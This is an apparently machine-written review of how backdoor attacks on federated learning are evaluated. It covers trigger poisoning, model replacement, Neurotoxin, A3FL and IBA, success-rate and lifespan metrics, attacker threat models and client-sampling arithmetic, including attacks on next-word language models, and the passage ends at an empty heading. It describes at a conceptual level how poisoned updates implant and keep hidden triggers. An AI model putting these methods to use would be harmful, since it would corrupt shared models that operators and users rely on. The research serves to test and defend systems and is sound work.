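# Evaluating backdoor attacks on federated learning: methodological problems and requirements

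## How a backdoor enters a federated model and why testing one is difficult

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. Phones, hospitals or factory machines each train a copy of the model on their own data, and a central server combines the results. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method and introduced its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Google uses it for next-word prediction in the Gboard keyboard, and Apple uses it to personalise the voice assistant Siri.

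Because federated learning keeps each participant's data private, the server cannot see what a participant trained on or check that it trained honestly. An attacker who controls a few of the participants, or clients, can therefore plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that makes the model give an answer the attacker has chosen whenever a particular feature, the trigger, appears in the input. The model works normally on other inputs, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor.

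Researchers have published backdoor attacks on federated learning since 2018 and compare them almost entirely in simulation, where results depend heavily on the settings. In *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, Lachnit and Karame (2025) reviewed 15 attack papers from leading venues and found no agreement on how attackers take part, how long they stay active or how the honest clients train.

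### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server holds the global model, with parameters $\theta_t$ (the numbers that training adjusts). It picks some of the clients at random and sends each a copy. Each of these clients trains its copy on its own data, usually for one or a few passes, and sends back the difference between the trained copy and the one it received. That difference is the client's update, $\Delta_k$. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the global model, and starts the next round from the result. The standard averaging rule is FedAvg:

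$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} w_k \, \Delta_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of clients in the round and $n_k$ is the number of training examples client $k$ holds. Many backdoor studies weight the $m$ sampled clients equally, at $1/m$ each, rather than by data. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark suite for these attacks, uses equal weights so that a malicious client cannot gain influence by exaggerating the size of its dataset.

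McMahan and colleagues used two digit-recognition models, each trained on its own 600 examples, to test whether averaging separately trained neural networks gives a useful result. The average performed badly when the two models started from different random parameters, but it fitted the full training set better than either model alone when they started from the same parameters. This is why every client begins the round from the same global model. A compromised client does too, and its update goes into the average like any other.

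### How the backdoor gets in

Backdoor attacks on ordinary deep-learning models came before those on federated learning. *Chameleon* (Dai and Li, 2023) credits the first pixel-pattern backdoor to one of these earlier attacks, BadNets. The attacker stamps a small pattern on some training images and changes their labels to a chosen target class, and the model learns to associate the pattern with that class. *Watch Out for the Lifespan* (Vuillod, Moëllic and Dutertre, 2025) used a red five-by-five-pixel square in the top left corner of satellite images. A trigger can also be a natural feature of the scene. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) trained a model to classify cars with racing stripes as birds.

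In the simplest federated backdoor attack, a compromised client follows the normal training procedure but falsifies some of its data. In the experiments of Vuillod and colleagues, a quarter of the client's images carried the trigger and the wrong label. The client's copy of the model learns both the ordinary task and the backdoor. The client sends the resulting update to the server, and FedAvg adds it to the sum above like any other. Some systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the combined updates, so the server cannot inspect individual ones.

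What works against the attacker is dilution. With ten equally weighted clients, one malicious update makes up a tenth of the average. Lachnit and Karame describe the effect by treating the honest and the malicious clients as two groups, where $\alpha$ is the attacker's share:

$$\text{change in the global model} = (1-\alpha)\,\Delta_{\text{honest}} + \alpha\,\Delta_{\text{malicious}}$$

If the two updates pointed in exactly opposite directions, an attacker with a tenth of the clients would need an update more than nine times as large as the honest one to prevail. Real updates conflict only along some dimensions, so a backdoor can build up over many rounds without such a large update. Still, the arithmetic helps explain why simple poisoning often failed in early tests. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried the BadNets pattern with poisoned data alone, the global model labelled 10% of the triggered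 images as birds, which is no better than chance because 10% of the images were birds.

An evaluation has to test the global model produced by averaging, because a backdoor that works on the attacker's local model may not work there. *A3FL* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) showed that an earlier attack, CerP, had a 100% success rate on the compromised client's local model but a far lower one on the global model.

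### Why honest training wears the backdoor away

If the attacker then leaves, only honest clients train the model. Neural networks trained on new data tend to lose what they learned from earlier data, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. The honest clients have no images that pair the trigger with the false label, so their training doesn't reinforce the backdoor, and each update may undo part of it.

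In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) give a toy example in which the backdoor depends on a single weight that the attacker has raised. If the ordinary task also uses that weight, any honest update may lower it again, so the chance that it stays raised shrinks with every round. In their example with a next-word model trained on Reddit posts, a standard attack's success rate fell below 50% after 11 rounds and reached zero after 24.

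How fast a backdoor fades depends on the honest clients' data. Dai and Li planted a backdoor that made the model classify cars photographed in front of a striped wall as birds, then removed selected classes from the data of the honest clients that trained afterwards. The backdoor lasted much longer when they removed the other car images and faded sooner when they removed the bird images. Removing anything else made very little difference. They explain this by the similarity between ordinary cars and the triggered images. Ordinary cars carry the correct label, so training on them counteracts the backdoor, while training on bird images reinforces the target class. Dao and colleagues explain the weakness of fixed patches in a similar way. In their account, the model has memorised a link between one pattern and one class, and continued training on correctly labelled images strengthens the natural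 features and weakens that link.

The decline is not always smooth, either. After a one-off attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw the backdoor's accuracy drop and then climb again. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) observed the same pattern on the same dataset in *DBA*. Measuring only in the first few rounds after the attack would have led to the premature conclusion that these backdoors had failed.

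### The attacks that recur

A handful of attacks appear in most comparisons, and the later ones are largely attempts to slow this erosion.

The usual baseline adapts BadNets to federated learning, with every compromised client using the same fixed patch and otherwise training normally. Model replacement, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced, enlarges a malicious update so that it outweighs the rest of the average and in effect replaces the global model with the attacker's. It is the original single-shot attack, in which each attacker contributes only once. Attackers in a multi-shot attack contribute repeatedly over many rounds. The distributed backdoor attack (DBA), which Xie and colleagues introduced, splits the trigger among several attackers. Each attacker trains on one piece, and the test images contain the whole trigger.

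Neurotoxin confines the malicious changes to parameters that honest clients seldom change much. Chameleon alters the attacker's local training so that the model's internal representation of triggered images moves closer to the target class and away from their original class. In A3FL, the attacker keeps optimising the trigger against a simulated global model trained to unlearn it. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues presented IBA as an "irreversible" attack. It uses a learned generator to make a barely visible trigger for each input and, like Neurotoxin, favours parameters that honest training rarely changes.

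These papers introduced the attacks, and each reported that its method outlasted earlier ones. Dai and Li, for example, reported that Chameleon lasted 1.2 to 4 times as long as its rivals. But the conditions differed from paper to paper. Xie and colleagues included all the attackers in every round of their repeated attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested Neurotoxin with exactly one compromised client in each round of the attack, and Nguyen and colleagues assumed a single compromised client that returns at fixed intervals. Each claim of greater durability therefore applies primarily to the set-up in which it was tested.

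### What an evaluation measures

Two quantities describe the global model at a given round. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on ordinary test inputs:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{\text{ordinary test inputs classified correctly}}{\text{all ordinary test inputs}}$$

The attack success rate, or ASR, measures the backdoor:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered test inputs assigned to the target class}}{\text{all triggered test inputs}}$$

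Both counts in the ASR exclude inputs that already belong to the target class. Xie and colleagues removed these inputs from their test data because a model that classifies a bird with a patch on it as a bird is correct. Including them creates a floor for the success rate, like the 10% that Bagdasaryan and colleagues found. Some papers call the success rate "backdoor accuracy", with or without this exclusion.

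An attacker needs a high attack success rate (ASR) and a clean accuracy close to that of an unattacked model, because a noticeable drop in accuracy could alert whoever runs the system.

The attack window is the span of rounds in which compromised clients may submit malicious updates. The follow-up period is the rest of the experiment, when only honest clients train. If the window ends at round $b$ and the experiment ends at round $T$, the follow-up lasts $T - b$ rounds. Dao and colleagues used a window of 300 rounds and a follow-up of 300, while Lachnit and Karame used a window of 200 and a follow-up of 4,000.

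Lifespan says how long the backdoor remains effective after the window closes. For a threshold $\gamma$, often 50%,

$$\text{lifespan}_\gamma = \max\{t : \text{ASR}_t > \gamma\} - b$$

If the window closes at round 1,200 and the ASR exceeds 50% for the last time in round 1,260, the 50% lifespan is 60 rounds. The metric comes from the Neurotoxin paper, and later papers have used several variants. With any version, the measured lifespan cannot exceed the experiment's follow-up period.

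### Why this is harder than testing a central model

An experimenter testing a backdoor in a centrally trained model can choose exactly how many poisoned examples go into the training set, then train the model and measure the result. A federated experiment gives less control over the amount of poisoning. The experimenter sets the compromised fraction, the share of all clients that the attacker controls, but how many of those clients take part, and when, depends on the server's random selection.

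When the server selects clients at random, the number of malicious updates varies between runs. Vuillod and colleagues compromised 5 of 100 clients, and the server drew 10 per round. With these settings, about 58% of rounds would include no attacker. A window of 30 rounds would include 15 malicious updates on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.6, so roughly one run in three would fall outside the range from 12 to 18. The clients' datasets also ranged from 0.5% to 1.5% of all the data. Vuillod and colleagues weighted clients equally, but under data-weighted FedAvg the largest client would count three times as much as the smallest, and the attackers' total weight would also depend on which compromised clients the server drew. Xie and colleagues included their attackers in every round, partly to remove the variation from random selection. This makes two attacks easier to compare,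 but it assumes that the attacker is always selected.

The result of a backdoor test also depends on when the backdoor is measured. Federated training often has no natural end, because clients go on updating a model throughout its deployment, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out. An attacker may also lose access to the compromised devices at any time. A system that trains briefly and stops therefore needs a different test from one that runs for years. Vuillod and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer, a large image model that had already learned from general photographs, with attackers present from the first round. Clean accuracy passed 95% in round 7, but the fixed patch did not reach a 95% ASR until round 29. An operator who stopped training at round 7 would have ended up with hardly any backdoor.

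The outcome of an experiment is a curve over rounds, and any single number omits part of it. An average over the whole attack window mixes the slow build-up with the final strength, so Dao and colleagues instead report the mean ASR of the window's last 30 rounds, along with the highest ASR and the lifespan. These measures can still lead to different conclusions. In their CIFAR-10 tests, the fixed patch ended the window with a similar ASR under FedAvg (58.2%) and under a server that takes the median of the updates (59.5%), but the backdoor's lifespan was 263 rounds under FedAvg and 6 under the median.

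The points on the curve also depend on one another. The ASR at the end of the attack window affects how long the backdoor lasts, and the window may end before a slow attack has fully built up. When Vuillod and colleagues lengthened the window from 30 rounds to 200 and changed nothing else, the ranking of the attacks by lifespan changed.

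## Deciding which deployment and which attacker to test

Before choosing any settings, an evaluator has to decide what real system the experiment represents and who is attacking it. Vuillod and colleagues single out two questions that studies tend to answer poorly or not at all: whether training will continue for the long term, and whether the attacker has only a limited time to plant the backdoor.

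Operators who train only until the model reaches a target accuracy should stop as soon as it does, before a slow-building backdoor becomes effective. When training continues while the model is in use, as with phone keyboards and models that predict machine failures, the backdoor has time to build up, but honest clients' training also has time to remove it.

Researchers limit how long attackers participate partly so that they can measure how long the backdoor lasts after the attackers leave. Vuillod and colleagues also think the limit is realistic in many cases, partly because the server may stop selecting suspicious clients or filter out their updates.

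The two answers together determine what is worth measuring:

| | Attacker active throughout | Attacker active for a limited time |
|---|---|---|
| Training stops at a target accuracy | ASR of the finished model | ASR of the finished model, for attacks early and late in training |
| Training continues indefinitely | How fast the ASR rises, and where it settles | ASR at the end of the attack window, then lifespan |

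Lifespan matters mainly in the bottom right cell, although many attack papers use it as their main claim. It is of little use to a company that trains a model for 20 rounds and then ships it.

### Phones or organisations

The next choice is what kind of client to simulate. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argued early and in detail that research on poisoning had drifted away from real deployments. Two of its four authors worked at Google Research. The paper's experiments test untargeted poisoning, which tries to lower a model's accuracy on all inputs, rather than backdoors, but its description of real systems applies to both kinds of attack.

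A federated learning system can be cross-device or cross-silo. In a cross-device system, the clients are phones or other small devices, from a few thousand to billions of them. The server picks a small fraction of them for each round. Each device can process only a little data, and some lose their connection before they finish. In a cross-silo system, the clients are organisations such as banks or hospitals, at most about a hundred of them. They all have ample computing power, take part in every round and stay connected.

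The deployment determines how compromised clients should enter the experiment. Under random participation, the server samples them like any other client, which suits phones. Under forced participation, the experimenter places a set number of them in chosen rounds. This is hard to justify for phones, but a compromised bank in a cross-silo system would contribute to every round, and in a system with ten members it would make up 10% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider this kind of attack unlikely because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software, but those reasons don't affect how much damage an attack would do if it happened.

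The most common simulation is a hybrid of the two. Dao and colleagues sampled ten of 100 clients per round for CIFAR-10, as Vuillod and colleagues did in their tests. These simulations have as many clients as a large consortium but sample them each round as a server would sample phones.

### How many clients an attacker could control

Shejwalkar and colleagues found that researchers studying untargeted attacks assumed the attacker controlled up to 25% of clients, and that those proposing defences assumed up to 50%. For Gboard, which has about a billion installations, 25% would be 250 million Android devices. They argue that the limit in cross-device systems should be much lower, at 0.1% of clients if the attacker only tampers with data and 0.01% if the attacker breaks into the devices and changes their updates.

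The argument against assuming that an attacker controls a large share of clients is mostly about cost. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each, rent access to a network of hijacked devices, or build one by compromising a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade anti-malware and anti-abuse services, and might need to pay engineers to keep the malicious code compatible with a training system that changes often. The same engineers could earn money from stolen logins, advertising fraud or ransomware. Someone whose position let them control a tenth of the clients, such as an insider at the app's developer, could probably also control the server, which the usual threat model assumes is honest.

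At $25 a phone, 0.01% of Gboard's installations would cost $2.5 million and 10% would cost $2.5 billion, before any other expense. In a system of 5,000 phones, 10% is 500 devices, which would cost $12,500. Because the cost depends on the number of devices, no single percentage is plausible for every cross-device system, and an evaluation should give the number of compromised clients as well as the fraction. The limits come from published surveys and discussions with experts in federated learning, so they are informed estimates and not counts of compromised devices.

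Backdoor studies that aim for realism still use far higher fractions of compromised clients. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a practical attacker as one who controls 1% to 10% of clients, and cites two earlier attack papers for the set-up. Even 1% is ten times the higher of the two limits that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed. Vuillod and colleagues compromised 5% of clients, and Dao and colleagues 10%. With 100 simulated clients, the smallest possible fraction is 1%, so testing 0.1% requires at least 1,000 clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated between 1,000 and 34,000.

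The gap matters because other clients' updates dilute a malicious one, and the model can forget the backdoor between malicious updates. If the server samples 10 clients per round from a population that is 10% compromised, it receives an average of one malicious update per round, with a tenth of the weight. If it samples 50 from a population that is 0.1% compromised, it receives an average of one every 20 rounds, with a fiftieth of the weight. A backdoor that faded as fast as the standard one in the Neurotoxin paper's Reddit example could largely disappear in that time.

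### What the attacker can change and see

An attacker can compromise a client through data poisoning or model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the client's training examples, and the client's own software trains on them as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the software and can alter the training procedure or the update itself. Shejwalkar and colleagues treat the choice as a trade-off, because data poisoning needs less access and so can reach more clients, but each compromised client has less effect.

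Access also determines what the attacker knows. The model a phone uses for everyday predictions is separate from the one it is training, so an attacker can't learn about the training model by using the app and would have to break into the device to read it. Shejwalkar and colleagues combined types of access, knowledge and timing into eight possible attackers and judged only two realistic. One poisons the data once, before training starts, and never sees the model. The other breaks into devices and adapts to each new global model that reaches them.

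The common backdoor attacks need different levels of access to the client, but papers often compare them at the same fraction of compromised clients. A fixed patch needs only altered data. Neurotoxin restricts which parameters the update changes, and Vuillod and colleagues point out that this requires more control of the client. A3FL optimises its trigger against the current global model, so its attacker must be able to read that model on the device, although Vuillod and colleagues class it with the attacks that only poison data. By the cost argument above, an A3FL attacker should control fewer clients than one who uses a fixed patch.

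Papers also differ in what they assume the attacker knows about the other clients and the server. Dao and colleagues give the attacker full control of local training on its own clients, but no knowledge of the honest clients or of the server's averaging rule. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the averaging rule. Chen and colleagues let compromised clients exchange past updates but rule out access to honest clients' updates, which some untargeted attacks require. They argue that an attacker who waits for the honest updates before preparing its own has to wait for the slowest client, and may then miss the deadline.

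Whether to allow enlarged updates depends on what the server can see. Attacks that enlarge their updates usually assume secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server. Chen and colleagues surveyed 14 platforms for federated learning, nine from industry and five from universities, and found secure aggregation in only four of the industrial ones. They exclude enlarged updates from their practical setting partly for this reason and partly because enlarging an update could significantly reduce clean accuracy in their experiments. An evaluation of a system that uses secure aggregation should include them.

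All 14 platforms in the same survey offer FedAvg, but only those from IBM, Alibaba and the Flower project list any protection against malicious updates, mainly Krum, a rule that keeps the update closest to its neighbours. Chen and colleagues therefore test FedAvg with no defence. The survey covers what the software supports, and an operator may have added protections or left existing ones switched off. Still, undefended FedAvg is a sensible starting point for anyone without better information about the system.

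### Devices, connections and deadlines

Most simulations treat every client as equally fast and perfectly connected. Shejwalkar and colleagues accept that real devices drop out, but argue that this makes no difference to security because it affects honest and compromised clients equally. Chen and colleagues, however, include slow devices and bad connections among the conditions that weaken attacks.

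The first argument holds on average if compromised devices are no slower than the rest. If the attack takes extra time, a server with fixed-length rounds will miss malicious updates more often than honest ones, and the attacker's share of the averaged updates will be smaller than the fraction of devices it has compromised.

In the vision-transformer experiments of Vuillod and colleagues, A3FL took more than 20 times as long as the fixed patch, DBA or Neurotoxin. Ordinary differences in speed between devices are much smaller. Chen and colleagues cite a benchmark in which an iPhone 16 Pro ran an image model in 1.7 milliseconds and a Samsung Galaxy Tab S8 took 3 milliseconds. A deadline long enough for the slower device could still exclude an attack as slow as A3FL.

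Dao and colleagues concluded in the 2026 version of *BackFed* that most of the backdoor attacks they examined need so much training time and computation that a server could stop them with a time limit. IBA is an especially clear case because its compromised clients keep training their trigger generator until it reaches a set success rate, however long that takes. In both IBA and A3FL, one compromised client must also produce the trigger or generator and pass it to the others, which adds communication time.

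These attacks do best when no deadline is enforced. With 10% of clients compromised and random participation, Dao and colleagues measured an ASR of 100% for IBA and 96.9% for A3FL at the end of the attack window on CIFAR-10 under FedAvg. Random participation alone therefore doesn't eliminate strong backdoors. Whether they would survive a realistic deadline depends on whether the attacker has to compute on the compromised phone or has faster hardware. An evaluation should state which it assumes, measure the time each attack adds to local training, and discard updates that arrive too late.

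### How much realistic conditions change the results

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested their lower fractions on the datasets FEMNIST (handwritten characters grouped by writer), CIFAR-10, and Purchase (shopping records). The server used plain averaging.

| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
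| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

They conclude that even undefended federated learning is highly robust in practice. Their data poisoning results support this. But one compromised client in 10,000 reduced accuracy on FEMNIST by ten points, which is hard to call robust. The case for robustness is much stronger with simple defences, where compromising 1% of clients reduced accuracy by less than one point in most settings.

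None of this shows that backdoors would fail at the same fractions. An untargeted attack has to damage behaviour that every honest client is training the model to improve, whereas a backdoor changes the model's answers only on triggered inputs, which honest clients don't have. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe untargeted attacks as harder to build.

The main evidence on backdoors comes from Chen and colleagues, who identify three gaps between research and practice. Attack papers assume too powerful an attacker, with many compromised clients that take part on schedule. Their simulations use data, devices and connections that are too uniform, and mostly use simple images. The papers also report a single final success rate, which hides instability and damage to the ordinary task.

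The experiments compared an ideal setting with a practical one, using six backdoor attacks on image datasets and four of those six on text and tabular datasets. There were 100 clients, with ten taking part in each round, and between 1% and 10% were compromised. In the ideal setting, all clients had similar data, equal computing power and reliable connections. In the practical setting, data was split unevenly among clients using a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.9 (lower values make the split more uneven). Slower devices trained for fewer passes, and devices with poor connections were more likely to miss sending an update. FEMNIST kept its natural division by writer in both settings.

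In the ideal setting, several attacks came close to the maximum ASR on many datasets, and the curves were fairly smooth as the compromised fraction rose. The practical setting produced a much more mixed picture, which Chen and colleagues present as curves averaged over the last tenth of training:

| Dataset | Type of data | Outcome in the practical setting |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs | Several attacks still reached a high ASR, though it could fluctuate widely |
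| FEMNIST | Handwriting | Even competitive attacks could fluctuate widely |
| IMDB and AG News | Film reviews and news articles | Several attacks still reached a high ASR, the stronger ones at little cost to clean accuracy |
| Texas100 | Hospital records | EdgeCase worked at every fraction; DBA, model replacement and Neurotoxin stayed much lower |
| Purchase100 | Shopping records | DBA reached a high ASR at one fraction, where clean accuracy collapsed; model replacement mostly failed |

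EdgeCase, which does so well on the hospital records, uses rare inputs from the edge of the data distribution instead of an artificial trigger. Realistic conditions made the most visible difference on tabular records, which backdoor papers seldom test. Much of the threat remained on photographs and text, the data these papers usually use.

The reason the results changed is less clear. Chen and colleagues credit random participation along with uneven data, devices and connections. But the parameters they give for the two settings differ only in data, devices and connections, and their appendix describes random participation as a rule for all the attacks. If that rule also covered the ideal runs, the comparison doesn't test the effect of participation. The experiment also can't show how much each condition contributes, because the practical setting changes several together. Separating their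 effects would require starting from the ideal setting and changing one condition at a time.

The weak attacks are also hard to interpret. The practical threat model rules out the enlarged updates that model replacement relies on. If Chen and colleagues applied this restriction to model replacement, it would largely explain why the attack failed on the shopping records. Their appendix does not specify the scaling factors, triggers, target labels or shares of poisoned data, some of which they adjusted during implementation. Readers therefore cannot tell whether an attack failed because conditions were realistic or because its settings were poor. The study is good evidence that conditions matter and that their effect varies by dataset, but weaker evidence about which attacks to worry about.

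### Ordinary risk and the worst case

Chen and colleagues conclude that idealised tests substantially overstate the risk of poisoning. Shejwalkar and colleagues had similarly said that the worst-case analyses behind much of the earlier literature are interesting in theory, but that their conclusions don't carry over to production systems.

Tests with well-resourced attackers are still worth running, because attackers choose their targets and methods, and a defence that holds only against poorly resourced ones may fail when it matters most. The cost estimates also depend on protections that could break. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator can keep out large numbers of fake accounts. If it can't, an attacker could control more than 0.1% of clients. They reply that an operator with this problem should fix its account security before deploying federated learning. That is sensible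 advice, but it doesn't help estimate the damage in the meantime.

Much of this disagreement goes away once the two quantities are written down. Let $a$ stand for a kind of attacker, with a given number of clients, level of access and period of activity. Let $p(a)$ be the probability that the system faces that attacker, and $A$ the set of attackers that could exist:

$$\text{ordinary risk} = \sum_{a \in A} p(a)\,\text{ASR}(a), \qquad \text{worst case} = \max_{a \in A} \text{ASR}(a)$$

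Suppose 98% of attackers would achieve an ASR of 3% and the other 2% would achieve 95%. The average ASR is then just under 5%, and the worst case is 95%. An operator deciding whether a time limit is worth the inconvenience to users with old phones needs something like the average, while a hospital network deciding whether a backdoor could ever cause a misdiagnosis needs the worst case. Reporting only the average would hide the dangerous attacker, and reporting only the maximum would not show how rare that attacker is.

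Both numbers are hard to obtain. Nobody has reliable values for $p(a)$, so a realistic experiment measures the ASR for one attacker that the experimenters consider typical. Dao and colleagues acknowledge that even their own settings, with a fixed population and 10% of clients compromised, may not match deployments in which devices come and go. A worst-case experiment finds the strongest result only among the attacks that someone tried. A better attack may exist, so a low ASR in such a test does not guarantee a low ASR against every attacker.

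An evaluator cannot find the worst case just by raising every setting. In the practical runs of Chen and colleagues, compromising more clients sometimes made an attack weaker, so a test with only 10% of clients compromised could miss a stronger result at 5%. The attacks also ranked differently once stability and clean accuracy counted, so evaluators cannot estimate ordinary risk by scaling down worst-case results and need a separate experiment for each.

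The worst case also has to be possible in the deployment under test. A phone keyboard with a billion users might face an attacker with unusual resources, but Chen and colleagues show with simple probability calculations that random selection makes the same few phones extremely unlikely to take part in every round. In a consortium of ten banks, however, one compromised member would normally take part in every round.

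## Choosing how clients are sampled in each round

A compromised client can change the global model only in rounds when the server includes its update. Two attackers who control the same number of clients can therefore have very different effects. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a review of attacks that spread a backdoor over several clients, argues that a model's exposure depends on the malicious updates that reach it, not on the fraction of clients that are compromised.

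The number of malicious updates in an attack window can be called the dose. The expected dose is the average over many runs of the same set-up, and the realised dose is the number in one run. The two are equal in every run only if the number of attackers taking part does not depend on chance.

### The participation schemes

Most simulations of random participation draw a fixed number of clients per round. Lachnit and Karame also describe a variant in which each client joins independently with some probability, so the number of clients also varies between rounds.

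Forced schedules can be sparse or dense. In a fixed-frequency attack, one compromised client participates every $f$ rounds, while Xie and colleagues' repeated attacks included all the attackers in every round.

In the single-shot attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, one enlarged update was enough to reach 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. An attacker who needs to be selected only once can wait, and if the server draws 10 of 100 clients per round, the wait is ten rounds on average. It is artificial, though, for the experimenter to choose the round and, with several attackers, their order and spacing. Single-shot results don't carry over to repeated attacks, partly because a defence that stops one kind may fail against the other.

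Researchers do not use the names of the schemes consistently. Dao and colleagues define a multi-shot attack as one where all attackers take part continuously during the window, but their main multi-shot experiments sample the attackers at random. If a paper reports only a "multi-shot attack", readers cannot tell how many malicious updates to expect.

### How far published set-ups differ

Of the 15 attack papers that Lachnit and Karame reviewed, eight assume a fixed pool of compromised clients and seven assume a fixed attack frequency. The attack lasts throughout training in six papers and from 1 to 330 rounds in the other nine.

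The table below gives nine of the 15 set-ups. Three of the attacks appear here for the first time: FCBA gives each attacker a different combination of trigger pieces, DarkFed works without data for the task, and 3DFed is designed to avoid detection. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Attack | Clients (total / per round) | Attackers | Window in rounds | Expected dose | Average share of updates |
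|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model replacement | 100 / 10 | 1% of clients | 1 | 1, if the server selects the attacker | 10% |
| FCBA | 100 / 10 | One every second round | 27 | 14 | 5% |
| A3FL | 100 / 10 | 5% of clients | 100 | 50 | 5% |
| Chameleon | 100 / 10 | One every round | 230 | 230 | 10% |
| Neurotoxin | 1,000 / 10 | One every round | 250 | 250 | 10% |
| CerP | 100 / 20 | 4% of clients | 330 | 264 | 4% |
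| DarkFed | 20 / 20 | 20% of clients | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| 3DFed | 100 / 100 | 30% of clients | 30 | 900 | 30% |
| IBA | 200 / 10 | One every tenth round | All of training | One per ten rounds | 1% |

Among attacks with a limited window, the number of malicious updates ranges from 1 to 900. Some of this variation is deliberate, since model replacement sends only one update and scales it up to compensate. But comparing the published success rates of A3FL and Chameleon means comparing an attack that used about 50 malicious updates with one that used 230.

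A fixed pool of attackers doesn't guarantee that the number taking part varies between rounds. The DarkFed, 3DFed and LIE experiments include every client in every round, so all the attackers always take part. Model replacement lasts for a single round, and the client numbers for one other paper are unavailable. That leaves only A3FL, CerP and F3BA (which flips the signs of some of the model's weights) as clear cases where the number of attackers in each round is random.

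"Fixed frequency" can be just as uninformative. Lachnit and Karame define it as one compromised client participating at a fixed interval of rounds, and they list DBA as attacking in each of 70 rounds. If all four of DBA's attackers joined each round, as in Xie and colleagues' repeated attacks, the dose would be 280 instead of 70.

Many papers do not report their sampling scheme. Lian and colleagues examined 15 papers that run DBA as a baseline, 11 of which propose defences. Eight do not say whether the server samples the attackers or the experimenter forces them into the round. In two, the server samples them, and in the other five they appear on a schedule or in every round. The 15 papers are not a random sample, but they come from leading security and machine-learning conferences.

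### Calculating the dose under random participation

Suppose the attacker controls $K$ of $N$ clients and the server draws $m$ different clients per round. The number of attackers in the round, $X$, follows a hypergeometric distribution:

$$P(X = x) = \frac{\binom{K}{x}\binom{N-K}{m-x}}{\binom{N}{m}}$$

The denominator counts every possible group of $m$ clients, and the numerator counts the groups with exactly $x$ attackers. The mean and variance are

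$$E[X] = \frac{mK}{N}, \qquad \text{Var}(X) = m\,\frac{K}{N}\left(1-\frac{K}{N}\right)\frac{N-m}{N-1}$$

In the set-up of Vuillod and colleagues, 5 of 100 clients are compromised and the server draws 10 clients per round, so it draws an average of 0.5 attackers per round. It draws no attacker in 58.4% of rounds, one in 33.9%, two in 7.0% and three or more in 0.7%.

The server makes a fresh draw each round, so the means and variances add up over the window. The variance is 0.432 per round, which gives a standard deviation of $\sqrt{30 \times 0.432} \approx 3.6$ malicious updates over 30 rounds and 9.3 over 200. Other schemes with the same five compromised clients give very different totals:

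| Scheme | Malicious updates per round | Dose in 30 rounds | Dose in 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random participation | 0 to 5, average 0.5 | 15 on average, standard deviation 3.6 | 100 on average, standard deviation 9.3 |
| One attacker every second round | 0 or 1 | 15 | 100 |
| One attacker every round | 1 | 30 | 200 |
| All five attackers every round | 5 | 150 | 1,000 |
| Single-shot, each attacker once | 0 or 1, enlarged | 5 | 5 |

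Forcing all five attackers into every round multiplies the expected number of malicious updates by ten. It also gives the attackers half the weight in an equally weighted average, although they make up 5% of the clients.

The standard deviation is 24% of the mean over 30 rounds but only 9% over 200, so chance matters most in short attacks. If an experimenter runs two attacks once each for 30 rounds, with separate random draws, the difference between their doses has a standard deviation of about 5 updates, a third of the expected dose. A difference of that size could easily make the weaker attack look stronger.

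When all clients take part, $m$ equals $N$ and the last factor in the variance is zero, so random and forced participation are the same. The choice between them therefore matters mainly in cross-device systems, such as those that train on phones, and hardly at all in a consortium whose members join every round.

### What a forced schedule implies about the attacker

Any forced schedule corresponds to a compromised fraction. If the schedule puts an average of $a$ malicious updates into each round of $m$ clients, an attacker under random sampling would need to control a fraction $a/m$ of all clients to get the same average. The total number of clients doesn't affect this fraction.

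The Neurotoxin set-up forces one attacker into the ten clients used in each of 250 rounds. This corresponds to an attacker who controls 10% of clients, or 100 of the 1,000. If the attacker controlled only one client, the server would select it 2.5 times on average, and in about 8% of runs would never select it. The forced schedule includes the attacker 250 times, which is 100 times that average.

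Chameleon's schedule also implies an attacker fraction of 10%. Xie and colleagues put four attackers among the ten clients in a round, which implies 40%, although attackers made up 4% of their 100 clients. But forced participation does not always favor the attacker. The IBA paper's schedule of one attacker every ten rounds implies 1%, a tenth of the fraction that Dao and colleagues used with random participation.

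Translating the share of malicious clients into an average number of malicious updates per round loses the information about which clients send them. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) note in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* that a realistic phone system might have ten million clients or more and select 100 to 1,000 per round. If it selects 1,000 of ten million, each phone is selected once every 10,000 rounds on average. An attacker who controls 0.1% of the phones would still average one malicious update per round, but almost all of these updates would come from different phones.

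This matters for attacks that use information from earlier rounds. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (Yoo and Kwak, 2022) strengthens an attack on language models by training the trigger against global models the attacker received in previous rounds. A single phone in such a large system would rarely have earlier models to use, so the compromised phones would have to share theirs.

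### How unlikely repeated selection is

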